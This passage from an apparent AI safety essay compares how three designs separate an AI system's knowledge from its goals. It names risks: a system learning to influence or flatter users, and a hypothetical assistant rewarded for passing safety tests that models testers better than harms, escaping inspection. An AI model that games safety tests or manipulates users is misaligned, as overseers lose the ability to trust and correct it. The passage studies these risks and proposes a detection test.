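| Design | Neutral training signal | Neutral data | Neutral categories | Replaceable goals |
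|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's two levels | needed, so that the model doesn't flatter the AI's plans | helpful | not needed, since it must represent people's own distinctions | needed, because ratings change with the model of people |
| LeCun's modules | needed for the world model | not needed, but gaps in the data limit later goals | not needed for each task, but the full model must keep enough detail | needed for new tasks, while the basic drives stay fixed |
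| Scientist AI | essential | needed in the sense that the AI must not choose data to serve a goal | not needed for people's values, but no hidden goal of the AI may shape them | users replace the question instead |

Scientist AI places the strictest requirements on the training signal. If training rewarded answers that pleased users or made later predictions easier to get right, the system could learn to influence people instead of describing the world. Training only on prediction may not prevent this, since the base models of Tice and colleagues had such leanings before any post-training. But those models were continuing text in the role of an assistant, and Bengio proposes training a system to explain such text without imitating the people who wrote it. The main open question about the design is whether training can keep explaining separate from imitating in a very capable system.

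None of the three designs requires the strongest form of neutrality, in which a model's categories are independent of anyone's values. A guardrail against harm would be useless without categories that reflect what people care about. The danger for these designs is a category or habit of attention that serves a goal the system has without its developers' knowledge.

### What developers gain or lose

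If a system's knowledge and goals are separate, developers can correct a mistaken goal without rebuilding everything the system knows. They can also test the world model once, on questions with known answers, and then use it for many purposes. Inspectors would know where to look for the system's goals. The robot's owner could read its reward file the way she reads the setting on a thermostat.

Separation creates a risk of misuse, because anyone else who gets hold of the system can replace its goal too. Millidge acknowledges that a reliable way to give an AI good values would probably also be a reliable way to give it bad ones, and thinks society will have to deal with this through governance. Aydin and colleagues would accept less flexible systems partly for this reason. A predictor without goals can also be misused, since someone could ask it which action is most likely to achieve a harmful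 aim and then take that action.

Developers who wrongly assume that knowledge and values are separate may delete a goal but leave its effects in place. The second-hand robot that still sorts plates into meat and dairy is a harmless example. A more serious one would be a research assistant that was once rewarded for passing safety tests, and that developed a detailed model of how testers work but only a vague one of the harms they test for. Even if its new reward were good and everything in its world model were true, its plans would still favour the considerations it represented best, and an inspector who checked only the reward would miss the problem.

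Developers who wrongly assume that knowledge and values can't be separated might give up on inspecting goals directly, or retrain a whole system when changing one part would have been enough. They might also reject designs, such as Scientist AI, that could work even if the separation is imperfect.

Developers can test whether a system retains traces of an old goal after being given a new one. They could give the same new goal to a second system that never had the old one, then compare which options each considers before acting. A difference in their final choices would be easy to see, but a difference in the options they consider could reveal a leftover goal before it causes harm. Both systems must have learned from similar data, because differences caused by the data would look the same as differences caused by the old goal. Training the second system also makes the test expensive.
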